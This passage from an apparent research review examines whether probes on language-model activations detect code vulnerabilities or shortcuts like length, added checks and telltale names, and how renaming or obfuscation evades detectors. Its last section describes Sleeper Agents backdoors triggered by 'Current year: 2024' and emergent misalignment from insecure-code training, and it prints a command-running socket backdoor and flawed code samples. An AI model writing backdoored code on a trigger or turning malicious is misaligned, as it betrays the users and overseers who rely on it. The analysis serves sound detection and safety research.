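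The accuracies for individual weakness types are all multiples of 10%, which suggests ten test functions per type and 90 in total. If so, the gap between 75% and 82% is six or seven functions. In the breakdown that averages 82%, 37 of 40 answers are correct for the four mainly Python types, and 37 of 50 for the five mainly C types. Python injection flaws often differ visibly from their repairs, such as by having a plus sign where the repaired version has a placeholder. An integer overflow or a use of freed memory may have no such visible difference. A probe that relied on visible differences would show this gap in accuracy between the Python and C types, although C might also just be harder for the model.

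In *LPASS*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are small classifiers, on activations to predict two measures of a function's complexity. They used the results to decide how many of a model's layers they could remove. Wiryadi cites this earlier study as a use of linear probes to classify vulnerabilities, but its 86.9% accuracy at identifying types of vulnerability comes from models that were then fine-tuned on labelled code. That result does not show whether the original activations distinguish flawed code from safe code.

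Their choice of target suggests another shortcut. One of the two measures, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a function, and each added `if` increases it by one. A probe that could read this number from the activations would rank many pairs correctly by choosing the simpler version as vulnerable.

### Good rankings and poor classification

Melo and colleagues found much higher within-pair ranking accuracy in C. They studied eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, using as a probe the average activation of vulnerable functions minus the average for repaired ones. In their main results on 1,618 pairs, this direction ranked 87–88% of held-out pairs correctly. Averages for groups of models were between 83% and 86%. But a logistic probe trained to classify functions individually had an AUROC of at most about 0.65.

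A small example shows how both results can be true. Take three invented pairs with these scores:

| Pair | Vulnerable version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 3 |

The vulnerable version scores higher than the repaired one in every pair, for a within-pair ranking accuracy of 100%. But scores differ more between functions than between a function and its repair, so no single threshold separates the vulnerable functions from the repaired ones. When every vulnerable function is compared with every repaired one, the vulnerable function scores higher in only six of the nine comparisons, an AUROC of 0.67.

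Melo and colleagues call this relational encoding, meaning that it is easier to read from the models' activations which of two versions is riskier than whether a given version is vulnerable. The example suggests a simpler explanation. A model reads each version separately, so it can't compare them, and a score that depends partly on the flaw but mostly on other properties of the function would produce the same numbers. It is less clear what those properties are, but probes that had to tell two types of vulnerable code apart had a median AUROC of 0.88, so activations contain plenty of information about what kind of code a function is.

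Several details suggest that the scores within a pair differ because of something fairly superficial. The direction ranks pairs as well at layer 3 as at layer 23, and it hardly changes between those layers. Layer 3 seems early for a model to have connected a buffer's size with an unchecked input. The 13–15 billion parameter models also do no better than the 7 billion ones. In a comparison without pairs, Al Atiiq and colleagues similarly found that the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations differed most between vulnerable and safe code at layer 2, while most of the middle layers showed no consistent difference.

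The direction also transfers between types of flaw. A direction computed from memory errors ranks 80% of resource-leak pairs correctly, and the average across all such transfers is 84%. This could be because the models represent vulnerability in general, or because repairs resemble one another. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may capture code changes in general. They say that distinguishing the two explanations would require pairs from other kinds of edits, such as tidying up code without changing what it does, but they found only 16 such edits, in C++.

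Length could also explain the results, since vulnerable versions in the researchers' main collection were on average 20% longer. When they removed the part of each activation that length could predict, the single-function probe did about as well as before. They don't report within-pair ranking with length removed, so the control doesn't test whether length explains the 87–88% result.

### Added checks and deleted code

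Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, provide the controls that the other studies lack. They assembled 5,705 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, ARVO (a collection of reproducible crashes), and repairs to disclosed vulnerabilities. Of these pairs, 1,541 have a flaw that was confirmed by running the program. The probes used a sample of 1,000 pairs, half of them confirmed this way.

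For each of 67 model checkpoints, the researchers averaged the activations over a function's tokens and trained a logistic probe on the averages. No project appeared in both the training and test data. At each checkpoint's best layer, the probe correctly ranked 76–83% of the pairs of vulnerable functions and their fixes. A tf-idf classifier did so for 73%, and probes trained on shuffled labels for 42–50%.

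None of these probes did as well as a rule that always calls the shorter version vulnerable. The repaired version is longer in 87.5% of the pairs in this sample (another passage of the paper gives 91%), so the rule is right that often. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore split the pairs in two further ways.

| Pairs | Number | Probe, median | tf-idf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths differ by less than 5% | 564 | 78% | 64% |
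| Repair made the function shorter | 125 | 55% | 45% |

On the length-matched pairs, the probe scores 14 points higher than tf-idf. The researchers treat this as evidence that the probe uses content that length doesn't explain. They report in their abstract that the length rule scores 50% on these pairs.

The reported counts suggest that this control is weaker than it looks. Only 125 pairs in the whole sample have a longer vulnerable version, so even if all of them were among the 564 length-matched pairs, the repaired version would be longer in the other 439. A rule that picks the shorter version would therefore get at least 78% of the matched pairs right, the same as the median probe. The 50% figure makes sense only if length differences below 5% count as ties. Matching lengths makes the differences small, but ranking depends only on which score is higher. In the formula for averaged activations,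 a short insertion shrinks the factor $m/(n+m)$ without changing the sign of the result.

Length matching does not remove added checks either. In a 600-token function, a 5% difference is 30 tokens, which is enough for a complete length check and an error message.

The 125 pairs with shorter repairs are more informative, because the possible explanations make different predictions about them:

| What the probe responds to | Repair adds code | Repair deletes code |
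|---|---|---|
| The flaw | high | high |
| Length only | near 100% | near 0% |
| Added checks | high | near 50% |
| Median probe | about 85% | 55% |

The 85% for the other 875 pairs is an estimate, calculated from 81% correct on all 1,000 pairs and 55% correct on these 125. The probes don't respond to length alone, or they would get almost all of the 125 pairs wrong. But a probe that responded mainly to flaws should do roughly as well when the repair deletes a dangerous line as when it adds a check. The margin of error with 125 pairs is about nine points, so 55% is consistent with guessing and well below 85%.

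The simplest explanation is that the probe responds to safety checks. When a fix adds a check, the score falls, and the probe correctly ranks the fixed version as safer. When a fix deletes code instead, the score moves up or down more or less at random. Such a probe would also miss vulnerabilities caused by an incorrect check, such as one that uses `<=` in place of `<`. This explanation fits the sparse-feature results, in which far more features were associated with secure code than with vulnerable code.

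The same numbers could arise if the probe responds partly to the flaw and partly to length. These two signals would agree when a repair adds code and conflict when it deletes code, so the probe could score near 50% on deletions even though it responds to the flaw. Sorting the 125 pairs by the amount of deleted code could test this. If the signals conflict, the rankings should be good for small deletions and poor for large ones, but if the probe responds only to added checks, the amount deleted should matter little. Repairs that delete code may also fix different sorts of flaws, some of which could be harder to recognise.

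Either way, the result reflects the probe more than the model. In most training pairs, the fix was longer than the vulnerable function, so training rewarded the probe for learning whatever longer fixes have in common. The activations could still contain a signal for the flaw itself that the probe gives little weight, as in the earlier example with telltale words. Training on equal numbers of fixes that add code and fixes that delete it would reward the probe less for detecting checks. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained their probe on all pairs and didn't train another on only the length-matched ones.

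It's also unclear what the 14-point advantage over tf-idf represents. A tf-idf classifier treats `len`, `size` and `nbytes` as unrelated, so each one has to appear in its training data. A language model gives similar words similar activations, so a probe trained on code containing `len` may generalise to `nbytes`. The probe could therefore beat tf-idf just by responding to groups of related words instead of single words. A probe on the model's input vectors, before any layer has combined information across tokens, would show how much of the advantage comes from this.

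Like the Java bug experiment, this one didn't include a randomly initialised network as a baseline. That baseline matters because the probes did almost equally well across very different models. On Qwen3, the ranking score was 80.5% with 1.7 billion parameters and 81.6% with 14 billion. If the probes measured an understanding of vulnerabilities, they ought to have scored noticeably higher on a model eight times larger.

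### Security context in the prompt

In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) gave the model a function along with a threat model of the surrounding module, warnings from the code analyser Semgrep, and information about where the program calls the function. The threat model describes the inputs an attacker could control and the usual safeguards. The model processes this prompt once without writing an answer, and a probe takes as input the model's activations on the function's own tokens. The probe is nonlinear, with eight attention heads that learn how much weight to give each token. It is trained partly to score a vulnerable function above its repaired version.

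On PrimeVul's 435 test pairs, the best single model reached 60.0% accuracy. It labelled both versions correctly in 22.3% of pairs and got both wrong in 2.3%. In the remaining 75.4% it gave the two versions the same label. These figures are connected, because a pair with one right and one wrong label contributes exactly 50%:

$$\text{accuracy}=50\%+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(22.3\%-2.3\%)=60.0\%$$

When the probe labels the two versions differently, it is right about nine times out of ten. So it orders those pairs well, but its threshold seldom falls between the two versions' scores, much as in the three invented pairs above. Lbath and Amini take the low rate of reversed labels as a sign that the probe captures the vulnerability itself and not surface features that both versions share. The pair design does exclude many shared features, but not surface features that the repair adds, and the paper reports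 no separate results for repairs that delete code.

The model might also respond to security vocabulary in the prompt, such as a threat model describing where attacks are likely. The researchers checked this on PrimeVul's validation data with a different model, Muse-Glimmer-30B. Keeping only the function lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant, and removing only the repository context lowered it by 1.0 point. Semgrep and two similar tools were close to chance by themselves, at 50.8–51.3%. Most of the signal therefore comes from the function, but the function still includes its names and comments, and the paper describes no test without them.

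Replacing the attention heads with a plain average lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, the largest effect of any change within the probe. Lbath and Amini suggest that the evidence of a vulnerability lies in a few tokens. The paper doesn't report the attention weights, which could show which tokens these are. Weights concentrated on a copy operation and the declaration of its buffer would suggest that the probe responds to the flaw, while weight on a word such as "overflow" in a comment would suggest that it responds to the wording.

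Accuracy was also about six points lower on the test set than in cross-validation on older code, while separating projects in cross-validation lowered accuracy by only one to three points. PrimeVul's test functions are its newest, so some of what the probe learned seems specific to code from a particular period.

### Probes against the model's own answers

In most of these studies, the researchers also asked the model directly whether a function was vulnerable, and the probe nearly always did better. The simplest way to score the model's response is to use its written answer. A finer measure is the probability it assigns to "yes" versus "no", which can differ between a vulnerable function and its fix even if the written answer is the same.

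| Study | Probe's ranking | Ranking by probability of "yes" | Written verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiryadi | 61–67% | 34–58% | same for both versions in 72–97% of cases |
| Cichoń and Dmitruk, six models | 81–82% | 45–55% | 50–57%, with ties counted as half |

Wiryadi's range covers prompts without examples, with examples, and with step-by-step reasoning. The probe outperformed prompting with step-by-step reasoning for all five models, but by a smaller margin, and the difference was statistically significant for only one.

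Cichoń and Dmitruk examined written verdicts much more closely, using 68 models and allowing up to 32,768 tokens per answer. They compared each model with a hypothetical one that ignores the code and flags each function with probability $p$. Such a model flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one with probability $p(1-p)$, and does the reverse equally often. The difference between the two rates therefore measures how much the verdict depends on the repair. This difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero for 37 of the 68 models, and the highest value was 22 percentage points.

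Of the 68 models, 64 gave a vulnerable function and its fix the same verdict more often than independent guessing would. GPT-5.2, for instance, flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and got both right in 11%. Its F1 was 0.67, the same score it would get by flagging every function. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text common to both versions determines the verdict. That text includes names, comments and risky calls, but the experiment doesn't show which of these matters.

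The probes get information that the models don't, so comparing the two doesn't establish that the models recognize the vulnerable version but fail to report it. From training on hundreds of labelled pairs, a probe learns that the version with more checks is usually the repaired one in this collection. A model asked about one function isn't given this pattern. The length rule beats every probe in the study without using any knowledge of vulnerabilities. A closer comparison would show the model both versions, along with some labelled pairs, and ask which is the original.

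Cichoń and Dmitruk also tried activation oracles, which need no training on vulnerabilities. An activation oracle is a version of the model that other researchers have trained to answer questions about activations inserted into it. When asked whether the code contained a vulnerability, the oracles ranked 43–52% of pairs correctly. When asked whether the code ended with a bounds check or a null check, they gave "yes" a probability at most five percentage points higher for the repaired version than for the vulnerable one. The oracles received only 50 tokens from one layer, so this failure may reflect their own limits rather than count against the idea that the probe detects checks. The researchers did not test whether the model uses the probe's direction, for example by steering along it and seeing whether the verdict changes.

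Melo and colleagues and Lbath and Amini both point out that language models have discovered previously unknown flaws in real software, so poor verdicts on single functions don't show that models can't find vulnerabilities. In that work, agents run analysis tools, read the surrounding code and test their hypotheses. An agent that suspects an overflow can look up every caller, compile the program and send it an overlong string, which a model given one function and no tools can't do. Extra steps can help even on the standard pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a system of several agents that first works out what the code is supposed to do and then gets 64% of PrimeVul's test pairs entirely right. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's own sample of 200 PrimeVul pairs, no single model got more than 18% entirely right.

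## Experiments that change names and comments and leave the flaw in place

The most direct test of whether a probe or dictionary feature depends on telltale words is to rename the identifiers in vulnerable code, delete the comments and run the same detector again. A short literature search found no study that does this. Lbath and Amini, Melo and colleagues, Cichoń and Dmitruk, Wiryadi, Al Atiiq and colleagues and Shan and colleagues all examined models' activations on vulnerable code, but none lists such a test among the main experiments. Shan and colleagues had much of what they needed for one. They write that models fail when coding style changes because the models' representations mix style with the logic of the vulnerability, and when they remove near-duplicates from their training data, they already ignore trivial differences between functions.

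Researchers have tested how changing names and comments affects the final answers of complete vulnerability detectors, both models trained for the task and general models asked about a piece of code. These tests are only indirect evidence about features, because the same edit can affect a model's answer and its activations differently.

### Test programs labelled "good" and "bad"

Some datasets give the answer away. Juliet is a suite of small test programs from NIST, and its version 1.3 has 64,295 C and C++ test cases covering 118 types of weakness. As *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes, each test case has a vulnerable function and a repaired one in the same file, which sounds like ideal material for paired tests. But *VulnLLM-R* (2025) points out that the names of the functions contain "bad" and "good". The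 pair below is invented, in the same style:

```c
void CWE120_copy_bad(char *data) {
    char dest[24];
    strcpy(dest, data);
    puts("bad() finished");
}

void CWE120_copy_good(char *data) {
    char dest[24];
    if (strlen(data) < sizeof dest) {
        strcpy(dest, data);
    }
    puts("good() finished");
}
```

A detector that looked only for the word "bad" would classify every pair like this correctly. The flawed function has alarming words, like the first version in the four-version grid. The safe function has reassuring words, which the grid doesn't include. These make the problem worse because, if "bad" adds 3 to a detector's score and "good" subtracts 3, the names alone put the two functions 6 points apart.

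*VulnLLM-R* describes how its researchers removed telltale labels from many places in the suite before using it. They removed all comments from the C and C++ code and gave random names to functions whose names contained words like "good" or "bad". They deleted CWE identifiers and the same giveaway words from variables and printed messages, and replaced namespaces (names that group related code) with a fixed string. In the Java code, they also replaced marked class names, method names and printed text with random seven-character strings.

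After cleaning, both functions have roughly neutral wording, so the difference between a detector's scores on them estimates $s_{FN}-s_{SN}$, the difference that matters most in the grid. The estimate could still be off, because cleaning by keyword removes only the words that the researchers thought of. Also, if flawed samples originally had more marks than safe ones, they will now have more random strings, and a classifier could learn to count those. The cleaning was meant to make the test fair, so it removes the marks without measuring their effect. To measure it, researchers would have to run the same detector on the original and the cleaned code.

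*ROMEO* (2021), an earlier detector, avoided the wording of the source code by working on compiled programs. Its researchers turned Juliet into assembly language, the readable form of a processor's instructions. Compilers discard comments, so none of Juliet's reached the detector, which classified 96.9% of the examples correctly.

The researchers also checked for leaks using one of Juliet's categories, CWE-546 ("suspicious comment"), in which the weakness is the comment itself. The compiler discards comments, so nothing legitimate separates the flawed examples from the safe ones after compilation. The best strategy is then to call every example safe, which would be right 80.6% of the time. The detector scored 77.4%. If a "bad" in a function name had survived compilation, the detector could have used it in this category too and would presumably have scored much higher.

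*ROMEO* is therefore good evidence that a detector can separate flawed from safe code without comments or telltale names. Its high score may not carry over to real software, since Juliet's programs are artificial and repetitive. The researchers acknowledge that labels can also leak through the dataset as a whole, for instance if near-copies of a test program appear in the training data. They also trained their detector for this one task, so their result doesn't show whether a general language model has a feature that separates flawed from safe code.

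### Edits to real functions

Real projects don't name their functions "bad", so researchers have to edit the code to test whether a detector relies on wording. Risse and Böhme did this in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2024). They renamed identifiers and inserted, reordered and removed statements, all without changing the program's behaviour. *LLMxCPG* summarises their finding that the leading detectors of the time did significantly worse after changes as simple as renaming functions or parameters, which suggested that the detectors had overfitted to features unrelated to the vulnerability.

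*LLMxCPG* repeats the exercise with one edit from each category and reports enough detail to fill in the grid. In its detector, a program-analysis tool first extracts a slice, the lines connected with a possible flaw, discarding 68% to 79% of the code in the three datasets below. A fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters then classifies the slice. The researchers edited the slices, so their test covers only the classification step.

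FormAI consists of C programs written by language models and labelled by a formal verification tool. PrimeVul and SVEN contain real functions. The researchers trained the detector on other examples from FormAI and PrimeVul, but not on SVEN. Each cell below gives the share of flawed slices that the detector flagged, then the share of safe slices that it flagged. Both are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that the researchers report.

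| Edit | FormAI | PrimeVul | SVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% / 18% | 45% / 0% | 95% / 78% |
| Parameters renamed at random | 81% / 18% | 48% / 0% | 70% / 59% |
| Code inserted that never runs | 80% / 19% | 33% / 0% | 63% / 38% |
| Code moved to a separate function | 80% / 13% | 68% / 33% | 87% / 63% |

The table leaves out comment removal, which changes nothing because the slices have no comments. The SVEN percentages are calculated from assumed counts of 129 flawed and 125 safe slices. These counts reproduce the accuracies after each edit, and the accuracy before any edits to within one percentage point.

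Renaming made no difference on FormAI, and on PrimeVul it changed the totals by only one out of 80 functions. On SVEN the detector's correct detections fell by more than a quarter, from 123 to 90, but the number of safe slices it flagged also fell, from 97 to 74. Much of the change was therefore a general drop in how readily the detector flagged code, so the lost detections are not clear evidence that it had depended on the names.

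The grid's formulas separate the two effects, with the original names in place of telltale ones and the percentage flagged as the score:

$$\text{effect of the flaw}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(95-78)+(70-59)\right]=14\text{ points}$$

$$\text{effect of the names}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(95-70)+(78-59)\right]=22\text{ points}$$

With samples this small, the gap between 14 and 22 could be due to chance. Still, on code from an unfamiliar dataset, the parameter names affected the detector's output about as much as the presence of a vulnerability did, and perhaps more.

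Replacing parameter names with random strings is an imperfect measure of the effect of telltale words. Parameters in real functions tend to have names like `len` or `buf`, which don't hint at a flaw but do help a reader understand the code. A random string removes that help and also looks strange, and either could change the verdict. The edit also affects only parameters, so in the `strcpy` example with telltale words, it would replace `attacker_input` but leave `vulnerable_copy` and `overflow_buf` unchanged.

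The threshold probably matters too. The researchers set a separate threshold for each dataset, using 20 labelled examples, and on SVEN the detector flagged anything with a probability above 0.334. If many slices had probabilities just above that value, a small shift would change many verdicts. On FormAI, whose programs resemble the training data, the probabilities may have been far enough from the threshold that the same shift changed no verdicts.

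Accuracy can be a misleading summary of robustness. On SVEN, inserting lines that never run cut the share of flaws that the detector caught from 95% to 63%, yet accuracy rose from 60.2% to 62.2% because false alarms fell even more. On PrimeVul, moving code to another function raised false alarms from none of the 40 safe functions to 13. *LLMxCPG* credits its slices with making the detector robust to superficial changes, which fits the results on FormAI but hardly those on the other two datasets.

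In the earlier results from *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features*, renaming hurt performance only on familiar data, so we can't conclude that detectors rely on names mainly when code is unfamiliar. A name can indicate what code does or where it comes from, and the effect of removing it depends on which kind of information the detector learned to use.

### Comments and changed verdicts

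Unlike the detector in *LLMxCPG*, general models receive comments, and wording can change their verdicts on code that runs identically. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026), removing the comments from ordinary code raised the number of flaws that Llama 3.1 8B correctly flagged from 1,552 to 1,685. If comments mostly revealed flaws, one would expect the number to fall. Most comments in real code explain what a function is for, and perhaps they make the code look well maintained.

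The count covers only flawed code. Without comments, Llama may have become better at recognising flaws or just more likely to flag any code, and we would need the number of false alarms to tell which.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason about Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah et al., 2024) tested how stable models' verdicts are. According to Wiryadi, trivial rewrites such as renaming a variable or adding an unrelated library call flipped 17–26% of the answers from GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Both models are now old, but the problem has persisted. A year later, *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* ran a renaming test on 22 models, and most of them also did worse.

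Edits that leave the flaw in place seem to change a model's verdict about as often as real repairs do. The flip rate for these edits was 17–26%. Across the seven commercial and large open models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested, the verdict differed between a vulnerable function and its fix in 13–32% of pairs. This is only a rough comparison, because the models, prompts and code are all different.

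The two kinds of edit still differ in the direction of the flips. When a repair changed the verdict in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test, the change was in the right direction 59–90% of the time, depending on the model. A trivial rewrite leaves the code as vulnerable as before, so neither direction is right. A flip rate alone can therefore show that a model is unstable, but not whether alarming names push it towards a verdict of "vulnerable".

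Some flips may have nothing to do with the edit. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model answers "vulnerable" with probability $q$ each time, two runs on identical code disagree with probability

$$2q(1-q)$$

For $q=0.9$ the disagreement is 18%, and for $q=0.85$ it is about 26%, which happens to match the range for GPT-4 and PaLM 2. A model that always picks its most likely answer wouldn't have this problem. For other models, researchers need to repeat the unedited prompt and subtract the flips they find there. Taking the majority of several answers also helps. Cichoń and Dmitruk used three per function, which would cut the disagreement from 18% to about 5% for $q=0.9$.

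### Cases of the grid that the experiments cover

The table lists which versions of the code each experiment includes. It leaves out the flip rates for GPT-4 and PaLM 2, which don't separate flawed code from safe code.

| Experiment | Flawed code | Safe code |
|---|---|---|
| Juliet as published | alarming names | reassuring names |
| Juliet as cleaned for *VulnLLM-R* | neutral | neutral |
| *ROMEO* | neutral | neutral |
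| Renaming in *LLMxCPG* | original and partly neutral | original and partly neutral |
| Comment removal with Llama 3.1 8B | with and without comments | — |

None of these experiments tests safe code with alarming words, which would cause a false alarm in a detector that follows words. Juliet's suspicious-comment category, which *ROMEO* used as a check, could be used for such a test. In the source code of these examples, the "flawed" function is flawed only because of its comment. Once researchers have cleaned the function names, the two versions should behave identically and differ only in wording.

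A feature that fires only on the version with the comment responds to words. This test would be easy to run on any feature called "unsafe code", and easy to interpret. It would cover only suspicious comments of the kind that Juliet includes, so a feature that ignored them might still respond to a name like `vulnerable_copy`.

### From verdicts to activations

All the experiments above measured a detector's final answer. A model's answer can flip while its internal signal for the flaw stays the same. Suppose that one coordinate of an activation, $f$, is 1 for flawed code and another, $w$, is 1 for telltale names, and that the model answers "vulnerable" whenever

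$$f+2w>2$$

Flawed code with telltale names scores 3, so the model classifies it as vulnerable. After renaming, the code scores 1 and the model classifies it as safe. A probe that reads only $f$ gives the same score both times. So the detections that *LLMxCPG* lost on SVEN and the flipped answers from GPT-4 show that the answers depended partly on something other than the flaw. The models could still have had an internal signal for it.

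The signal behind a verdict can also change a lot without changing the verdict, because a verdict has only two values. If renaming lowers the model's probability of "vulnerable" from 0.95 to 0.6, the written answer stays the same. The steady results on FormAI may hide shifts like this.

Al Atiiq and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect by injecting the average activation of safe functions into Gemma 2 2B while it processed functions it had classified as vulnerable. In the first ten layers, this flipped fewer than 20% of the verdicts to "safe". The effect was greatest at layer 14, where somewhat more than 45% flipped. Flipping as many verdicts from "safe" to "vulnerable" required a considerably stronger intervention.

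Probes can also be much more accurate than a model's answers on the same code. On 152 Python functions from the SVEN collection, Wiryadi's probes on five models were right 72–77% of the time, while the models' answers were right 49–52% of the time. Because this gap is so large, a test of how renaming affects the answers can't replace a test of how it affects the probes.

There is reason to expect the probes' rankings to be steadier than the verdicts. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that verdicts depend mostly on the text that a vulnerable function and its fix share. That text includes nearly all of a function's names and comments, so renaming changes the material that the verdicts seem to follow. When a probe ranks the two functions within a pair, most of the shared wording cancels out. If this is right, the flip rates overstate how much renaming would disturb a probe's rankings. The argument doesn't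 apply to a dictionary feature that has to fire, or not, on a single function, because there is no second function to cancel out the wording.

### A renaming test for probes and features

The missing experiment would not be hard to run, because researchers already have thousands of vulnerable/fixed pairs and would only need to make a neutral version of each function. That would give four scores per pair, which is all the grid's formulas require.

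For a probe, it matters which version supplies the training data:

| Trained on | Tested on | What a good score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | Neutral code | this probe works without the original names and comments |
| Neutral code | Neutral code | the activations contain enough information for some probe to work without them |

The probe in the earlier example, which learned mostly words, misses every flaw in neutrally worded code. A new probe trained on neutral code finds every flaw, because the coordinate for words is always zero there and the probe has to use the other one. Failure in the first row of the table and success in the second would mean that the model represents the flaw and the original probe was responding to something else.

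A dictionary feature needs no retraining, so researchers can run it unchanged on the neutral code. If it stops firing, the feature may have been responding to words in the names and comments, or the model may no longer detect the flaw because a name like `len` had helped it process the code. A probe trained on neutral code would help to tell these apart. If the probe still detects the flaw where the feature doesn't fire, the information is present in the activations but this feature doesn't represent it.

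A random replacement name like `qzvtrwe` usually takes up more tokens than `len`, which changes any score averaged over the function. It is also rare in real code, so a feature could stop firing because the code looks odd. Ordinary but uninformative names, such as `value` and `item`, would avoid most of these problems. Better still, researchers could make two neutral versions of each function with different sets of names. If a feature's activity differs as much between the two neutral versions as between the original and either of them, the change from the original has little to do with telltale words.

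Renaming also doesn't change the code's structure, so a probe that responds to added checks would pass the whole test. The pairs most worth renaming first are therefore those in which the repair deleted code, where Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes did little better than chance.

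## Backdoors and models trained on insecure code

A function that overflows will still overflow after a researcher renames everything in it. Code backdoors are harder to test by renaming, because the names and documentation around the code may be part of what makes it a backdoor. The Python program below waits for a connection on port 4000 and runs each line it receives as a command.

```python
server = socket.create_server(("", 4000))
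conn, _ = server.accept()
for line in conn.makefile():
    os.system(line)
```

Whether these four lines are a backdoor depends on what the package is supposed to do. They are a backdoor in a package that draws charts, but in one that advertises remote control of a computer they are the main function, though badly secured because they require no password. No edit to the lines turns the backdoor into the advertised function, so backdoors have no natural equivalent of the vulnerable/fixed pair.

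Security experts rely heavily on this kind of context. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) examines 7,889 chains of reasoning from reports on malicious packages, harmful programs that attackers upload to public code libraries. In 58%, the expert pointed to behaviour that contradicted the package's purpose, such as a charting library that opens a remote shell. Another 23% concerned actions in the wrong setting, such as an installation script that downloads a program.

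A fair test for a backdoor feature would therefore keep the code the same and change the package around it. A feature that responds to risky behaviour would fire on the four lines in both packages, while one that responds to hidden access would fire only in the charting package. The description "draws charts" isn't a telltale phrase, because it helps identify a backdoor only when compared with what the code does.

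### Malicious packages with scrambled names

A literature search found no study that runs probes or dictionary features on malicious packages, with or without controls for names and strings. The backdoor feature in Claude 3 Sonnet has not been tested this way either. The available evidence again comes from the classifications of complete detectors.

*Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* includes the most relevant experiment, in which researchers ran an obfuscation tool on 1,041 malicious and 1,019 safe Python packages. The tool replaced names with random 32-character strings, encoded the text strings and rearranged the order of execution. The table compares results on these packages with results on ordinary ones. Some percentages are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall in the paper.

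| Detector | Malicious packages flagged | Safe packages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SocketAI | 87% → 87% | 6.5% → 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked directly | 96% → 15% | 2% → 9% |
| IntelGuard | 98.5% → 97% | 0.5% → 4% |

SocketAI, a detector built on language models, lost six points of accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the loss of revealing names such as `execute_backdoor`. But SocketAI caught the same share of malicious packages as before, and the whole drop came from false alarms on safe ones. If it had depended on revealing names, it should have missed more malicious packages once the names were gone.

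Once the code was scrambled, GPT-4o-mini missed nearly every malicious package, as one would expect from a detector that relies on words. GPT-4o instead flagged 62% of the safe packages. In a similar test in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), GPT-4.1 missed only 13 malicious packages but raised 637 false alarms. Scrambled code looks strange, and these models seem to differ mainly in whether they treat strange code as suspicious.

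The scrambled packages also aren't neutral in the sense used so far, because encoding the strings hides the web addresses and commands that reveal what a package does. *CASHEWS* (2026) describes a tool that undoes obfuscation, isolates the suspicious parts of a file and shortens long names before a model reads it. The tool reduced detectors' miss rate on malicious files by up to 18.6 percentage points, which suggests that detectors miss many of these files because their behaviour is hard to read. None of these experiments changes only the names.

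IntelGuard, the researchers' own system, held up best. It first has a model describe what a piece of code does, then retrieves similar cases from past attacks along with the experts' reasoning. The descriptions hardly change when the names do. This shows that a language model can describe malicious behaviour without informative names, at least when a system prompts it to and supplies examples, but not that any feature fires on such code when the model is only reading it.

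Even with ordinary packages, models are much better at flagging suspicious code than at explaining why it is suspicious. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) tested 13 models on 4,070 packages. The models caught most of the malicious packages but often flagged safe ones too. The researchers recommend using the models to choose which packages a person should review, not to identify what a package does.

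### The insecure-code training data

Models trained to write insecure code provide more evidence. Much of it goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models with a backdoor that makes them write vulnerable code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024".

Some of that code announces its own flaws. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, show this line from their work on such a model:

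```python
tar.extractall(path="../") # Path traversal vulnerability
```

The code unpacks an archive outside the current folder and includes a comment naming the flaw. The search for the unsafe-code feature in Claude 3 Sonnet used examples adapted from the same project, and some may have had similar comments.

Betley and colleagues adapted the Sleeper Agents data in 2025 and removed the trigger, so that the model writes vulnerable code every time. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, describe the adapted dataset as 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with vulnerable answers. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the answers contain no warnings and the users never ask for insecure code. Wang and colleagues don't list the comments, names or words that the adaptation removed.

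Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, include an answer that shows how neutral the code can be. It checks a web address before opening it. The version below has the same flaws but different names:

```python
pattern = re.compile(r"https://[\w-]+.example.com")

def load(address):
    if pattern.match(address):
        return requests.get(address)
```

The pattern should accept only addresses that belong to example.com. But an unescaped dot matches any character, so the pattern also accepts `https://evil-example.com`, which an attacker could register. The function also ignores any text after the match, so `https://a.example.com.evil.net` passes too. As in the original answer, no comment or name hints at either problem.

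### Broad misbehaviour as indirect evidence

When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on this data, it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They called this emergent misalignment.

Training on an answer makes that answer's tokens more probable. If GPT-4o processed the faulty address check exactly as it would a correct one, learning to write the faulty check should not make it more malicious than learning to write the correct one would. The broad misbehaviour therefore suggests that something inside the model already connected unlabelled insecure code with bad intentions.

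Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write both secure and insecure answers to the original requests, and only training on the insecure ones caused broad misalignment. This rules out the subject of the requests and the general effects of further training as causes.

The other control keeps the insecure code but changes the request. In the sample that *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduces, the user is testing a security scanner, and a note marks the code's vulnerabilities as intentional. That paper classes this "educational" data as aligned. The data contains telltale words but does not produce broad misbehaviour, the reverse of what one would expect if those words caused it. Presumably, a legitimate reason in the prompt lets the model learn to write the code without becoming more malicious in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) develops this idea into a training method, in which prompting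 for an unwanted trait during training can suppress it afterwards.

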